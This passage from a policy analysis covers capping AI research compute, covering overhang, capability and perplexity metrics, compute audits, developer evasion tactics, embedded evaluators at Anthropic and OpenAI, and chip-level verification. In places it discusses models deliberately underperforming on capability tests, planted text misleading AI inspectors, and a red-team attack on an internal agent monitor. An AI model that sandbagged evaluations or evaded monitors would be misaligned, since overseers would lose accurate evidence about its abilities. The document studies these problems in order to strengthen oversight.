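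The AI Futures Project criticises its own floors for a different reason. Holding capability research to a constant share of compute gains most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Suppose that, without a limit, AI would pass through three equally large stages of improvement in 12, 6 and 3 months. If the floors made every stage take four times as long, they would add 36 months to the first stage, 18 to the second and 9 to the third.

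The group thinks the delay would be most valuable in the last stage, when the danger of moving too quickly is greatest and people would have more capable AI systems to help with safety research and governance. The nine-month rule spreads the delay better because it has more effect as progress speeds up, but the group considers it worse than a well-run system that responds to risk. Under the group's preferred system, outside assessors would estimate how much danger each company's work posed, and the company would have to keep that danger below a set level. It could move quickly while that was safe. The group admits that this system would take longer to prepare, depend on the assessors' judgement and be easier for a government to abuse.

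The AI Futures Project says that if developers cannot keep rivals from stealing or copying their models, it may be better to spend more time at lower levels of capability, when the models are less worth taking. Starting the floors before the Automated Coder milestone would shift the delay earlier, lengthening the wait for the milestone more than the period after it. The group also thinks an early start would give regulators practice, and it warns that a government that waits for the milestone might never act.

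A regulator that wanted to gain more time later could tighten the compute cap as AI improved. If the three stages slowed by factors of two, four and eight, the cap would add 12, 18 and 21 months. That adds 51 months in total instead of 63, but the last stage would take two years instead of one.

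## Adjusting the cap as AI becomes more efficient

A fixed cap on research compute loosens as AI methods become more efficient. Suppose a regulator cuts the number of chips that the developer with 1,000,000 chips can use for research from 600,000 to 60,000. Once better methods make each chip ten times as productive, the developer can do as much research as it did before the cut while still obeying the rule.

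The cap would still slow the developer's research, because without it all 600,000 chips would have become ten times as productive. But the people who review research and respond to new models do not get faster at the same rate as software. If the cap is meant to give them time, the regulator has to track how fast research is actually going as well as how much the cap slows it.

### How long a tenfold cut lasts

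Published estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient range from about 3 times a year to about 60 times. At 3 times a year, efficiency grows tenfold in about 25 months. The table shows how many months efficiency gains would take to cancel out a tenfold cut in computing power.

| Efficiency gain per year | Fixed cap | Cap set as a share, chips tripling each year | Fixed cap that also slows efficiency gains |
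|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 13 | 71 |
| 6 times | 15 | 10 | 44 |
| 16 times | 10 | 7 | 28 |
| 60 times | 7 | 5 | 19 |

The fixed-cap column assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the published rates. Researchers estimated these rates for training, based on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Experiments and research agents might become more efficient at a different rate.

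The cap should also slow efficiency gains, since developers need compute to find better methods. The last column shows an estimate of this effect from the previous section's production formula, with ρ at −0.2 and people supplying a quarter of today's labour. Under these assumptions, the cut slows research by a factor of about 5.7 at first, and research speeds up again as efficiency improves. The cut lasts nearly three times as long as in the fixed-cap column.

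That column is probably too optimistic, because it leaves out anything a capped developer learns from others. felipecalerof warns that published research and ideas spreading between companies could keep methods improving across the field even if each company is capped. The true figure for a fixed cap probably lies between the two columns.

A cap set as a share of the developer's computing power loosens faster than a fixed cap because it also grows with the developer's stock of chips. If chips and efficiency both triple each year, the research capacity it allows grows ninefold. To keep that capacity level, the regulator would have to lower the share by about 17% every month. It would have to lower a fixed cap by about 9% a month, from 60,000 chips to 20,000 after a year.

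A regulator may be willing to let research capacity grow. If it accepted a doubling each year while efficiency tripled, it could lower the cap by a third, to 40,000 chips. Whether the regulator wants capacity to grow or stay level, the law should state the intended growth rate, so that everyone can see that leaving the number of chips unchanged is a decision to let research speed up.

Lowering the cap by 5% or 10% once a year would barely affect how capable the next model is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so even developers that give up a large share of their compute lose less ground than one might expect.

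### Whether a cap makes developers more efficient

A cap also gives developers a reason to put their best researchers on getting more out of each experiment, because they cannot run more of them. If this worked well enough, efficiency would improve faster than it would without a cap, and the cap would become less effective more quickly.

felipecalerof's reply is that many new methods only work at large scale. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, would not have worked in a model as small as GPT-2, however much compute researchers had spent looking for it. Testing a new approach to training also takes runs about as large as those behind the leading models. A cap on research compute limits how many of these runs a developer can afford.

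Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, go further and treat work that uses very little compute as negligible. They want a definition that companies cannot easily get around, and leaving out small jobs keeps it manageable. But they are assuming that this work is negligible, and Barnett's catalogue of training improvements includes some that needed little compute. The AI Futures Project expects people would keep making inference more efficient even if a developer had to use all its compute to serve customers.

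Developers short of chips already have good reason to look for more efficient methods, and a cap would add to it. But a cap would also prevent many of the experiments needed to find those methods. Efficiency gains would therefore probably slow overall, though by less than research that needs large runs. The regulator cannot rely on this slowdown, and should measure how fast efficiency is improving once the cap is in force.

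### Overhang

felipecalerof illustrates overhang, the progress that builds up under a limit and takes effect when it ends, with a six-month pause on training runs above a given capability. Chip makers and researchers would carry on working during the pause. If developers' chips and the efficiency of their software each tripled every year, each would grow about 1.7-fold in six months. A developer could then start its next training run with the equivalent of three times as much compute as before.

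The timing matters because felipecalerof thinks preparation achieves most during a "critical window", when AI is advanced enough for researchers to study a danger directly and get useful help from AI, but not yet very dangerous. A pause that ends before the window opens only delays the window. If the catch-up growth then happens during the window, the window is shorter than it would have been without the pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likewise calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position.

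A limit that lasts through the window avoids this problem but builds up a larger overhang. As chips and methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to reach the forbidden level of capability. The temptation to break the limit also grows, because a company that does so makes a bigger jump in capability. felipecalerof thinks enforcement could eventually become infeasible. The AI Futures Project uses the term "dry tinder" for compute that a long international agreement keeps out of capability research, because it could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

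A cap on research compute creates less overhang in methods than a pause on training, because it also slows the search for better methods. But it leaves the developer's chips in place. Under the AI Futures floors, the developer in the example would use 50,000 chips for capability research. If the floors ended overnight, the developer could go back to 600,000, twelve times as many, as soon as it was willing to turn customers away. Raising the cap in steps would prevent this jump, and each step would use up some of the overhang.

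felipecalerof gives several reasons why the overhang may stop growing or shrink:

- If a cap lasts for years, slower progress in AI could reduce demand for chips. Chip makers learn by producing in volume, so hardware would improve more slowly too.
- Chips are already scarce, and demand may stay above supply even under a cap, which would leave less unused capacity to build up.
- AI progress may slow by itself as good ideas become harder to find or physical limits get closer. A regulator could keep the limit until then, and there would be little left to release.

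The first two reasons do not fit together well. If customers take every chip the cap frees, few chips stand idle, but chip makers lose no sales and have no reason to slow down. An external-inference floor makes this more likely because it pushes developers to find customers for those chips. felipecalerof admits it is hard to be confident about any of these effects.

### What to measure

Someone has to decide when to tighten or loosen the cap, and on what evidence. felipecalerof finds no single best sign of a software intelligence explosion and suggests combining several. These include how much AI raises productivity, how much of a company's compute goes to internal use for research, and how fast scores rise on an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

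Productivity is the weakest of these measures because most of the evidence comes from asking staff, who would have reason to understate their productivity if high answers led to a tighter cap. The share of compute going to internal inference is easier to check against company records, but the regulator should start recording it well before the cap takes effect, because the cap will change the share.

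Capability scores are the closest measure of what the regulator cares about, and they reflect efficiency gains that a count of chips would miss. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government use them to adjust its compute floors. Independent testers would need access to developers' unreleased models, and the index would ideally include private benchmarks that developers could not train for.

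A company might train its models to underperform on tests if it expected high scores to bring a tighter cap. The same could happen under a capability ceiling, and auditors could use the same checks to catch it. They should also compare the scores with the model's daily work at the company. If a model does badly on coding tests but writes most of the company's code, either the tests are flawed or the model didn't show its full ability on them.

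Even scores produced honestly are noisy. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was just under twofold, but the true figure could easily have been higher. Under a rule that tightened the cap once the pace doubled, Anthropic could have argued that it was below the threshold, and a worried regulator could have argued that it was above. The rule therefore has to state in advance whether it uses the central estimate or one end of the uncertainty interval.

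A regulator also cannot tell from a rise in the scores what caused it. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI says its progress in pretraining accelerated steeply in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly because of automation. A regulator worried about speed should respond whatever the cause, but one worried about AI improving itself would also need to know what the developer's AI agents contributed.

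### Who decides, and how quickly

felipecalerof would give the decision to a central body but worries that it would react too slowly. One solution is an automatic trigger, which would tighten the cap as soon as a measurement passed a set threshold. Another is a schedule based on a forecast of progress, which would apply unless the body overrode it.

A schedule gives companies time to plan, but it depends on a forecast that could be badly wrong. If a regulator expected efficiency to triple each year and lowered the cap by two-thirds to match, but efficiency grew 16-fold, research capacity would still grow about fivefold that year. If the regulator instead planned for 16-fold growth and efficiency only tripled, capacity would fall by about four-fifths. An automatic trigger responds to what actually happens, but a faulty test could set it off.

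The two would work better together. The regulator could lower the cap each month at the low end of the published rates, and an automatic trigger could halve it for three months if independent tests showed a sudden jump. That would give the central body time to find out what had happened. Loosening the cap should always require a deliberate decision, because a mistaken increase during rapid progress could be hard to undo, while a company would lose some months of research from a mistaken cut.

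felipecalerof sees a case for starting with a weak limit, which would be easier to pass into law, and tightening it as evidence comes in. The counterargument is that once a government has the power to slow AI down, it may use that power when another measure would work better. An automatic trigger with the same thresholds for every frontier company would reduce that risk.

### Larger allowances for safer companies

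felipecalerof's larger allowances for companies with an approved safety case would give them a commercial reason to do more safety research. The regulator could also let progress continue where the danger was low, which would release some of the overhang.

But the regulator would have to judge the safety case, and experts disagree about what counts as enough protection. This is partly why felipecalerof prefers caps and taxes to detailed safety rules. A bonus for safety would bring the disagreement back, with large amounts of compute depending on the outcome. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press outside assessors to conclude that their AI is not risky, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can resist.

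The AI Futures Project's own risk-based system shows how hard the judgement would be. Its illustrative limit is about a 1% chance per month of AI irreversibly taking control from people, or of a similar catastrophe. Assessors have no past cases to base such an estimate on, and two careful assessors could easily reach figures several times apart. A mistake would matter less if the increase in the allowance were small. For example, a regulator could let an accepted safety case raise the allowance by at most half, and end the increase whenever the company trained a significantly more capable model, because the old safety case would provide little evidence about the new model.

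### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability directly

OpenAI has proposed limits on the capability of AI itself. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. Sam Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

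OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other tests, the most promising basis for the thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for using it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its perplexity is lower when it gave higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

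OpenAI reports loss, the logarithm of perplexity. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%. According to the Free Press Journal, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity in models with a loss below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

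A limit on loss would stay equally strict as methods improved. If the limit were 0.70, a developer that learned to reach 0.70 with a tenth of the chips would still have to stop there. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR staff member, speaking personally, similarly says he thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to drive much of the recent acceleration.

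However, the limit would not slow developers before they reached it. While they waited for permission to exceed it, they could keep improving their methods and buying chips, so an overhang would build up, as it does during a pause. The longer the safeguards took, the more developers would gain from convincing others that weaker safeguards were good enough.

In a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories because they test on different datasets and train on different mixtures of data, though he believes they can find a way. Microsoft's AI chief also says the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Auditors could help by testing every company's models on the same private text and measuring the loss per character, since companies divide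 text into tokens differently. But a model trained mostly on code would still have an advantage on code.

The measure also misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Reasoning has made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss might have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models. Developers under such a limit would have a strong incentive to move their compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

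Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could use loss as an early warning, before the developer had spent months on reinforcement learning. But Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system would need to make up for.

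It is also unclear where the limits should be. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Pachocki expects that as models get closer to it, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger jumps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps. According to PYMNTS, he did not propose a first limit or a date.

For now, loss would work better as one of the measurements for adjusting a compute cap than as a replacement for it. The cap would slow developers before they reached a dangerous level, and a drop in loss could show that the cap had become too loose. The regulator would still need to test finished models to detect what they learn after pretraining.

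## Checking that a developer keeps to the limit

A limit on research computing works only if someone outside the developer can find out what its chips are doing, but the developer keeps most of the records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that an inspector has to confirm both that a developer's declarations about its computing use are accurate and that it has no undeclared uses. They were writing about agreements between rival states, but a regulator checking a domestic company has to do both as well.

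Much of this work is compute accounting, in which the auditor adds up every declared use of a set of chips and compares the total with the amount of computing the chips could have done. If the two differ, either the records are poor or the developer is hiding something.

### The audit, step by step

The developer first gives the auditor a list of every chip it owns or rents, including each chip's type and location. The auditor then compares the list with chip sellers' invoices, contracts with cloud suppliers and electricity bills. The cloud suppliers' records matter most, because AI developers rent most of their chips and suppliers need to know who used which chips to bill them.

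Without those records, outsiders would miss many chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15%, because it looked only for large sites. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A developer allowed 50,000 chips for research could double that number with five hidden sites of about 10,000 chips each.

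The auditor then obtains the job records. The software that assigns work to chips can log when each job started and ended, which chips it used, which account submitted it and what code it ran. The log should also include a hash of the model's weights, so the auditor can tell which model did the work. The developer should send each entry to the auditor as soon as the job ends, because if it handed the log over months later, it could edit it first.

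For research agents, the auditor may also rely on the developer's own monitoring system, but should test it first. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Next, the auditor compares the declared jobs with the chips' capacity. Over 30 days, the developer with 1,000,000 chips has 720 million chip-hours available. To find how many are unexplained, the auditor subtracts the hours when chips were idle or under repair and the hours that the declared jobs used.

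The totals can match even if the developer is hiding research. Suppose it reports that 700,000 chips served customers, but 665,000 could have done the same work. It could run research on the other 35,000, which is 70% of a 50,000-chip allowance, and every chip-hour would still have a label. To detect this, the auditor needs to know how many tokens a group of chips should produce per hour. It could find out by replaying a sample of customer requests on the same kind of chip. Some spare capacity will be legitimate, because developers keep extra chips ready for busy periods. Baker and colleagues list as an open research challenge the more general problem of estimating how efficiently a given set of chips could run a given job.

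The auditor also checks whether a sample of jobs is labelled correctly. The sample should be drawn at random from chip-hours rather than from jobs, because one training run can use more computing power than millions of customer requests. If 20,000 of the 700,000 chips labelled as serving customers were really doing research, a sample of about 100 chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip-hour of research. If only 5,000 were doing research, the auditor would need about 420 chip-hours for the same chance. If the auditor recognised disguised research only half the time, the sample would need to be about twice as large in each case.

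One clear case of hidden research is enough to prove that a developer broke the rule, but measuring how much it hid is harder. If auditors mistook 1% of customer work for research, they would wrongly count 7,000 chips against the developer.

Staff interviews can reveal work that is missing from the records. Auditors should ask about facts rather than estimates. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it concluded that a staff survey in the report was little evidence about the overall risk, for reasons including the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of answering such surveys accurately. An auditor would learn more by asking engineers which chips they used last Tuesday and comparing their answers with the log.

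Finally, the auditor compares external inference with customer records. The tokens that the chips produced for customers should roughly match the tokens on customers' bills, and the bills should match bank deposits. The auditor can also contact a sample of customers to confirm that they exist and bought what the records show. Financial auditors already check companies' revenue in similar ways. Free use is harder to check because it generates no payments, and a developer could give its own research agents free accounts. The auditor would have to look for accounts that run all day or work on the developer's code.

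### How accurate the audit has to be

Suppose an audit of a developer with 1,000,000 chips leaves 2% of the chip time unexplained. Jobs may have crashed before the software logged them, or the clocks on two systems may disagree. But 2% is equivalent to 20,000 chips, or 40% of a 50,000-chip research allowance. The auditor could not tell whether the developer was using 50,000 chips for research or 70,000.

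The smaller the allowance is compared with the developer's total computing power, the more accurate the audit has to be. If the regulator will tolerate an overrun of at most 10%, the unexplained computing time must be no more than 10% of the allowance.

| Research allowance (of 1,000,000 chips) | 2% unexplained, as a share of the allowance | Most unexplained time for an overrun of 10% |
|---|---|---|
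| 500,000 | 4% | 5% |
| 300,000 | 7% | 3% |
| 50,000 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0.2% |

A regulator that tightens a cap to keep up with more efficient methods needs more accurate audits each time. If a cap fell from 60,000 chips to 20,000 over a year, audits would need to be three times as accurate by the end. Each hidden chip would also do more research by then.

With an allowance of 50,000 chips, the permitted error of 0.5% has to cover both unexplained time and research that the auditor mistakes for something else. The 35,000 chips hidden among those serving customers would be seven times the permitted error, even if the developer had given an explanation for every chip-hour.

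The regulator could count all unexplained time as capability research. If 2% were unexplained, the developer would be allowed only 30,000 chips of declared research instead of 50,000. The developer would then have a strong reason to keep good records, since it could not gain by losing a log. But it would also have more reason to mislabel research time, so the auditor would have to put more effort into checking samples and customers.

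The penalty for exceeding the limit must also be large enough to deter developers. At $2 per chip-hour, within the range of prices Denain and Wu use, running 20,000 chips for a year costs about $350 million. A developer that hides research on that scale presumably expects to gain at least that much. If it thinks auditors have a 50% chance of catching it, a fine would have to exceed $700 million to deter it.

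### Evasions and the signs they leave

The table lists ways to get around a cap or an external-inference floor and the signs an auditor could look for.

| Evasion | Signs |
|---|---|
| Labelling research as customer service | Chip time with no matching payment; "customer" sessions that open the developer's own code |
| Selling inference to a friendly customer that returns the output as training data | Payments in both directions; large data transfers from a customer |
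| Training on customer logs | Training jobs that read the files where the developer stores customer sessions |
| Selling inference to an affiliate that does research | A large customer with the same owners or staff as the developer and few customers of its own |
| Renting chips without declaring them | Payments to an unlisted supplier; a model that no recorded job produced |
| Stockpiling data before the rule starts | A burst of data generation before the start date; later training jobs that read the old files |

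Evasion through a friendly customer would be one of the hardest kinds to catch. The customer could buy $100 million of inference from the developer, use it to generate coding exercises, and sell the exercises to the developer for $110 million. The inference would pass the customer check because a real customer paid for it. The auditor would therefore have to look at what the developer buys as well as what it sells. If the customer instead provided the exercises in exchange for a discount or an investment, there would be no purchase to find, and the auditor would have to trace where the developer's training data came from.

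An auditor could also test from the outside whether a developer trains on customer logs. It would open ordinary customer accounts and put invented facts into its sessions, such as the rules of a programming language that does not exist. If a later model could reproduce those facts, the developer had probably trained on the sessions or bought them from someone who had kept them. A model might not learn a fact that appeared only once, so the auditor would have to repeat each one across many sessions. A developer that broke the rule could still pass the test by filtering or rewriting the data before training.

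Undeclared chips are easiest to find through what they produce. A finished model should have records that trace it back through its training run to the data and earlier checkpoints used to make it. If a model appears on the developer's systems and no recorded job could have trained it, someone trained it elsewhere. This check works less well for research results, because an engineer can learn from an experiment on hidden chips and use the idea without copying any files.

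A developer could offset much of a cap's first year by stockpiling training data before the cap took effect. If it used its 150,000 agent chips to generate data for three months, it would use 37,500 chip-years, equal to nine months of a 50,000-chip allowance. The auditor could list and hash every large dataset on the day the rule starts, and the regulator could then deduct the compute used to make any dataset the developer later trains on from its allowance. The developer would have to keep records of how it made the data, and the regulator could assume a high figure when those records were missing.

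### What embedded auditors and whistleblowers add

An auditor who visits once a quarter sees only what the developer has prepared. An embedded auditor works at the developer every day, with access to internal systems and staff, and could notice a team discussing a project that has no computing jobs in the log. The AI Futures Project proposes that third-party or government auditors act "like privileged internal employees" to confirm that inference reported as external really is external.

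The group also thinks that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them by law might be enough to verify how developers use their compute, if the government imposed harsh penalties. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly think that the threat of legal action may make domestic enforcement feasible today without new technology. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, they recommend that Congress pass whistleblower protections.

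Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. How well they work depends on how many people know about any cheating and how loyal those people are. If 100 employees know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, there is an 87% chance that someone will. If only ten know, the chance is 18%.

As AI takes over more research, fewer people may know when a developer breaks the limit. Hiding 20,000 chips today would probably require engineers, researchers, finance staff and a supplier to keep quiet. If AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, a few managers might be able to hide that many chips on their own. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring a named employee outside management to sign off on how the developer uses each large group of chips. That employee would always know how the chips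 were used and would be personally liable for a false statement.

### How far Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out their commitments

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called the plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

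Anthropic has gone further than the other company. It announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

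These arrangements would not be enough to audit a compute cap, because METR still has no access to customer data or model architecture. Auditors could not confirm that external inference serves real customers without seeing customer data. They also could not calculate how much computing power each token should need without knowing the architecture, though they could still measure it by running the model. Anthropic could solve the first problem by letting a separate financial auditor examine bills and payments without reading any conversations.

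Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people could still do the sampling described above, since checking a few hundred chip-hours, at an hour or two each, would take them a few weeks. But they would struggle to do that alongside their current job of studying risks, incidents and safety practices.

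METR's other evaluations of Anthropic are separate from this programme. The November report on Anthropic's speed-up came from a different project that began earlier, according to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and their access is much narrower. The terms appear in thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

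- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
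- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of these projects checks how OpenAI divides its compute. OpenAI's published examples of what assessors may see include source code, training data and monitoring systems, but not job records or customer bills.

The assessors also cannot speak freely with staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI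 has refused to confirm something.

These terms would seriously weaken an audit of a cap, because an employee who knew about hidden research would have to go through the company to reach the auditor. thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and that the firings could discourage others from talking. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

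OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak with employees not on the approved list. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge.

Both companies choose who evaluates them and can change the terms. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that such auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies make firm, public commitments. Mathur reports that Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. To check a compute cap, that law would need to guarantee evaluators access to job records, supplier contracts and customer bills, and let them speak privately with any employee.

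### Checks for parties that do not trust the records

A rival company or a foreign government may not accept an audit that relies on the developer's records and on auditors from the developer's country. Baker and colleagues propose six ways to verify compliance, which could back one another up. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The three technical ones are security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these six methods, but that it will probably be possible to evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

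Power meters are the simplest technical check. Large training runs usually draw more power than inference, with peaks that occur across many chips at once, while inference tends to draw power more evenly. Fist and colleagues report early evidence that telling the two apart may be trivial if nobody is trying to hide anything. They consider it an open question whether the method would still work if a developer tried to make training look like inference. Even a perfect meter could not distinguish internal from external inference.

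**Network taps** copy the data that passes between chips so that an inspector can compare it with the declared work. During training, large numbers of chips exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas chips running a copy of a model to answer requests mostly communicate within a small group. A tap could therefore expose a training run that the developer had declared as inference. Inspectors could add taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. Researchers still have to work out how to prove from the data that a cluster ran only the declared job. Taps between chips also would not show who requested an answer. A tap on a data centre's outside connection might show where answers went, but a research agent could look like an outside customer if its requests went through an affiliate or a relay.

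**Attestation** relies on hardware that can produce a signed statement of what code it is running. Some chips can already do this in a basic form. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stronger version, in which a tamper-proof case holds the AI chip and a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign statements. The second processors could combine their records to prove, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than a given amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount or any other details. Their owners or a group of governments could also program them to enforce a rule, such as refusing to run a large job without a licence.

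Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of chip-based checking is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure or to handle only simple rules. Baker and colleagues point out that existing chips may also need replacing. Attestation can prove which model a chip ran and how much work it did, but not whether a customer or a researcher asked for it.

**Workload receipts** build on attestation or on the developer's own logs. For each job, the developer gives the inspector a record that commits the developer to a particular model, code, data and amount of compute. The inspector picks a few jobs at random, re-runs parts of them on a trusted set of chips and checks that the results match. Fist and colleagues compare this to a tax audit, where the chance of an inspection deters cheating even though nobody examines every receipt. The check is difficult because a model can give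 slightly different answers to the same request, and because a developer could design code or data to pass a partial check. Matching receipts also prove only that the declared jobs happened, so compute accounting is still needed to show that there were no others.

Receipts could help separate internal from external inference if customers digitally signed every request they sent. The chip would include the signature in its receipt, and the inspector would count chip time as external only if the receipt had a valid signature. The developer could still invent customers, so someone would have to check that each signature belonged to a real, independent buyer, but they would be checking a list of customers instead of billions of requests.

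**Inference-only data centres** would physically prevent large training runs. One way is to limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data, so that each group can serve a model but can't work with thousands of others to train one. Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on network speed or delay in five of the eight proposals they compared. If the developer moved its 700,000 customer-serving chips into such buildings, inspectors would need to look for large training runs only among the other 300,000. A single group could still run small experiments and research agents, and generate training data. These data centres would therefore be much better for enforcing a ban on large-scale training than for enforcing a cap on all research.

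**AI inspectors** come closest to telling internal from external inference, because they can read the requests. A trusted AI model would examine the developer's private records, report only whether the developer had broken the rule, and then have its memory erased. It could detect, for example, that a supposed customer was editing the developer's training code. But the developer would know that a model was reading the records and could plant text in them to mislead it. Fist and colleagues expect developers and inspectors to keep adapting to each other's tactics.

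Fist and colleagues say none of these technologies is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. They recommend building a pilot data centre that combines several checks and having skilled attackers try to defeat them. A regulator that needs to enforce a cap soon would therefore have to rely mainly on records, embedded auditors and whistleblowers, and add technical checks as they become reliable.

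Hidden chips would remain a problem even if every known data centre were perfectly monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to monitor known sites and track new chips, partly because very few companies make the most advanced chips and their key components. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, as illegal work becomes possible with fewer chips. For the developer in the example, the 10% tolerance amounts to 5,000 chips, about half the capacity of the smallest data centre that satellites reliably find.

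### Which partial limits are hardest to check

A cap on all research compute is the easiest partial limit to check. Chips are expensive and use a lot of power, suppliers keep their own records of them, and customers pay for most external inference, so an auditor has several sources to compare with the developer's figures. An external-inference floor is easier to check than a cap that names research directly, because the auditor only has to confirm which inference served real customers. A rule with a separate safety allowance takes more judgement to check.

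A limit on the number of instances is harder to check, because no one outside the developer, including its suppliers and customers, knows how many agents a group of chips is serving. The auditor would have to use compute accounting to confirm that the serving software's logs cover every chip, and then rely on those logs. The logs would also need to be detailed, because a monthly average of 10,000 instances could hide days with 30,000. A limit on total tokens would be somewhat easier to check, because the auditor could compare the number of tokens with the chips' capacity.

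Rules on which models may do which tasks are the hardest to check, because a violation can use very little computing power. If the developer with 1,000,000 chips used 100 of them to ask its new model for research ideas throughout the 14-day waiting period described by The Straits Times, that would take 33,600 chip-hours, or about 0.005% of its total for the month. A compute audit would not detect this, and a quarterly inspection might not begin until long after the wait had ended. To catch the violation, an auditor would have to know which model did the work and what the work was for.

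How hard it is to check compliance depends mostly on the exemptions. If a new model could do no internal work during its wait, any internal job with that model's hash would break the rule, and checking would be easier than counting instances. If safety work is exempt, someone has to read the jobs and sort them. Petrie and colleagues describe encrypting a model's weights so that only chosen devices can unlock them. A developer could use this to limit a new model to the safety team's machines during the wait, and auditors would only have to examine the work done there.

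## Choosing between a partial limit and a full stop

A full stop would avoid much of the sorting and measuring that makes partial limits hard to check. If a developer is barred from using AI for research, nobody has to decide whether an interpretability tool counts as safety work or count how many instances a group of chips is running. But "full stop" can mean two different rules, and the one that sounds stricter would slow research less.

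### Two kinds of stop

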